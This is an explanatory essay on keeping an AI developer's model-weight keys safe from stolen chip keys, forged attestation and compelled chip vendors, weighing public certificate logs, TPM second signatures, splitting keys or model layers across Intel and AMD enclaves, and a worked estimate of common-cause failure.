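A vendor can forge a certificate for one victim without being noticed, because nobody else sees it. If relying parties refused any certificate that wasn't in a public log, the vendor would have to publish the forgery before using it.

Such a log has to prevent its operator from removing entries unnoticed. The operator hashes all the entries into one short value and signs it. Changing an old entry changes the value, so anyone who kept the earlier value can detect the change. The operator could still show the victim a separate version of the log, so customers or independent monitors need to compare the values they receive. Two conflicting values signed by the operator would prove the deception.

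After cases like DigiNotar's, browser makers began to require certificate authorities to log the website certificates they issue, which lets a website's owner look for certificates it never requested. Neither Intel's nor AMD's certificate specification describes a similar log for chips.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for requests too demanding for an iPhone, is a working example of a software log. According to Apple's 2024 description, the company records the measurement of every software release in an append-only public log, and a user's device encrypts its request only to servers that attest to a release in that log. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. If a government ordered Apple to install spying software on these servers, Apple would have to list that software in the public log, or users' devices would refuse to send the servers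 their requests.

The log covers software, but Apple also designs the chips and issues the servers' certificates. A false certificate could make a server appear to run a listed release when it doesn't. Apple says it inspects the hardware before use with an outside observer present, but Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that independent third parties can't verify Apple's hardware checks. As another safeguard against targeted orders, requests travel through a relay run by another company and don't identify the user, which makes it hard to send one person's requests to a tampered server. The developer's key server lacks this safeguard because everyone involved knows whose weights it protects.

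Google publishes signed measurements of the start-up firmware for its virtual machines. Customers can compare these with the measurement in a TDX report to check that their firmware is an official release. But Google keeps the signed measurements as files in its own storage, not in a log that would show whether it had added a special release for one customer.

A log helps with the chip's own firmware only if the report shows exactly which file the chip loaded. A TDX report includes a hash of the TDX module, so the developer could reject a module that Intel had signed but never published, though altered microcode could presumably falsify that hash. AMD's report identifies firmware by version number, so malicious firmware with a normal version number would still pass.

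A certificate log also can't detect a vendor that uses stored secrets to sign as a real chip. The log mainly helps against thieves, and against orders that a vendor would fight harder if obeying them left public evidence. It puts little burden on the developer, but the developer can't introduce it without the vendor.

### Asking for a second signature

The developer can require a signature that doesn't depend on the chip vendor's keys. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records hashes of the software the machine starts and signs them with its own key. Cloud providers also offer virtual TPMs, which do the same in software.

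*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance, that combines the two kinds of evidence. The enclave puts a hash of the TPM's public key into its TDX report. The relying party checks the report against Intel's certificates and the TPM's statement against the cloud provider's. It then checks that both record the same software at startup. An attacker who takes the report from one machine and the TPM statement from another fails these checks.

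Phala's *Attestation integration* describes a similar check on Google Cloud that uses Google's virtual TPM as the second source. Sakurai quotes measurements of about 300 milliseconds for a signature from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one. This delay hardly matters for a key server that deals with each machine only when it starts. The protocol doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures a virtual machine only at launch and has no registers for software loaded later.

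Requiring a second signature, from the cloud provider, is the first rule here that seriously hinders a compelled chip vendor. Intel can certify a false key for server 412, but it can't produce the provider's signature. That signature has to identify a machine in the developer's own account. Otherwise the attacker might rent a machine from the same provider and get a genuine signature for that one.

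This requires the developer to trust the provider more. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider won't attack its own hardware because it would lose more in reputation than it could gain. But a court order can compel a cloud provider to act despite that loss, just as it can compel a chip vendor. If both are American, one government can compel both. A provider in another country would be a better choice, as long as it keeps its signing key there and no American parent company can use the key.

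The signature also doesn't stop malicious firmware on the real server 412. The machine's own TPM would sign as usual, because a TPM can't inspect everything the processor does. But the provider would have to install the firmware or let someone else do it, so the vendor would still need the provider's help.

### Requiring two vendors' enclaves to agree

The developer might also try to avoid relying on any single chip vendor. Suppose it moves its key server into the cloud, where the server has to run in an enclave. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes such a server, a key broker that releases the key to a model's weights. If the server runs on an AMD machine, a flaw in AMD's protection could expose every key it holds.

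Splitting the key between two vendors' enclaves avoids this. Suppose the key is the digit 7. The developer picks a random digit, say 3, gives it to an Intel enclave, and gives 4 to an AMD enclave, because 3 + 4 = 7. The key is always the last digit of the sum. Someone who learns only the 3 knows nothing about the key, because the other share could be any digit from 0 to 9. Real keys work the same way with much larger numbers.

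Splitting the key protects it in storage, but the server that uses the whole key still depends on one vendor. When server 412 starts, it requests a share from each enclave, and each enclave checks the server's attestation report. If server 412 has an AMD processor, both enclaves rely on AMD's signature. A forged AMD report would pass the Intel enclave's check as easily as the AMD enclave's, and the attacker would receive both shares.

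To remove that dependence, the developer must ensure that no machine ever holds the whole secret. This is practical for a signing key, because protocols exist that let two machines produce a signature together without combining their shares of the key. It is harder for model weights. The developer could run the first half of the model's layers on Intel machines and the rest on AMD machines, with a different key for each half. An attacker who forged an AMD report would then get half the weights, which is a serious loss but not a working model. However, the machines would have to exchange data to produce every answer, and the Intel machines would still see users' prompts.

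The second vendor helps only if the two don't fail for the same reason. Memory probes, for example, work on both. Chuang and colleagues used the same method to take attestation keys from Intel machines and signing keys from a program inside an AMD virtual machine. They didn't take AMD's attestation key, but someone who wants the weights may not need it, since a probe on each machine could expose the key to each half of the model.

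If one cloud provider runs both Intel and AMD servers, the same technician can reach both. Both kinds of server would probably also use Nvidia GPUs. Intel and AMD are both American companies, so using both offers no protection against the US government. A Chinese vendor such as Hygon would be under a different government, but it would be subject to China's intelligence law. Arm's design might eventually offer another choice, though Sakurai could find no production hardware for it in 2026.

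### The chance that two vendors fail in the same year

A short calculation shows how much a common cause of failure matters. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has good data on how often a vendor's attestation fails completely.

Suppose each of two vendors has a 5% chance of such a failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both vendors fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%, which is one-twentieth of the risk with one vendor.

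Now suppose that 1% of years bring an event that defeats both vendors at once, such as a new memory attack or a government order to both. To keep each vendor's total at 5%, the chance of a failure from its own causes has to be about 4.04% in the other years. The chance that both fail is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² ≈ 0.0116, or about 1.2%.

The 1.16% chance that both vendors fail is about a quarter of the failure rate with one vendor, but nearly five times what it would be if the two failed independently. The common cause accounts for roughly 86% of the joint failures. Halving each vendor's own failure rate would only reduce the joint rate to 1.04%, whereas halving the chance of the common event would reduce it to 0.66%. A developer using two vendors should therefore prioritize separate operators and governments over a slightly more reliable chip.

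The calculation applies only if an attacker needs both vendors to fail. If the key server accepts a report from either one, a single failure is enough. With the same inputs, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 9.75% if the failures are independent and about 8.8% with the common cause, compared with 5% for a single vendor.

An attacker may also steal one share this year and the other three years later. The developer can keep such a pair from revealing the key by regularly changing the shares but not their total. In the example, it adds 5 to the Intel share and subtracts 5 from the AMD share, wrapping from 0 back to 9. The shares become 8 and 9, which still add up to a number ending in 7. An attacker who stole the old Intel share, 3, and later steals the new AMD share, 9, gets a total ending in 2.

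### The rules applied to the 1,000 servers

Each table entry shows whether a rule would keep the model key from an attacker who has what the column describes. In every case, the attacker can reach the key server and already has the encrypted weights.

| Rule | One stolen chip key | An extractable generation | A stolen vendor key | A compelled vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest versions only | Only if an update has changed the key | No, if the root secret leaks | No | No |
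| List of 1,000 chip identifiers | Yes, unless the chip is listed | Stops outsiders, not the servers' administrators | Stops only invented chips | Stops only invented chips |
| List of 1,000 public keys | Yes, unless the chip is listed | Stops outsiders, not the servers' administrators | Stops false certificates, not malicious firmware | Only if the vendor can't calculate the keys or alter the servers' firmware |
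| Proof of location | Yes, unless the chip is in the data centre | Stops outsiders, not the provider's staff | No, if the thief copies a real identifier | No |
| Report tied to the connection | No | No | No | No |
| Public log of certificates | No | No | Exposes a false certificate | Exposes a false certificate, but not the use of stored secrets |
| Provider's second signature | Yes, unless the thief can get that signature too | Stops outsiders, not staff who control the TPM | Stops false certificates, not malicious firmware | Yes, unless the provider helps |
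| Key split between two vendors, then combined on one server | No | No | No | No |
| Model split between two vendors | Half the model leaks | Half the model leaks | Half the model leaks | Half the model leaks, or all of it if a government compels both |

The measures in the two rows that contain only "No" protect against other threats, one against relayed reports and the other against a break-in at the key store.

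For a developer worried about competitors and criminals, a chip list and strict minimum versions are the obvious first steps. They need no new hardware and block the cheapest known attack, in which someone extracts a key from a machine at home. A second signature is worth adding if the provider supports it.

A developer that fears a government needs the second signature to come from a company outside that government's reach. If it can't arrange that, the safest choice is to run its most valuable model on machines in its own building instead of rented servers. The key server then wouldn't have to send the model key to a machine that the developer knows only through a vendor's certificate.
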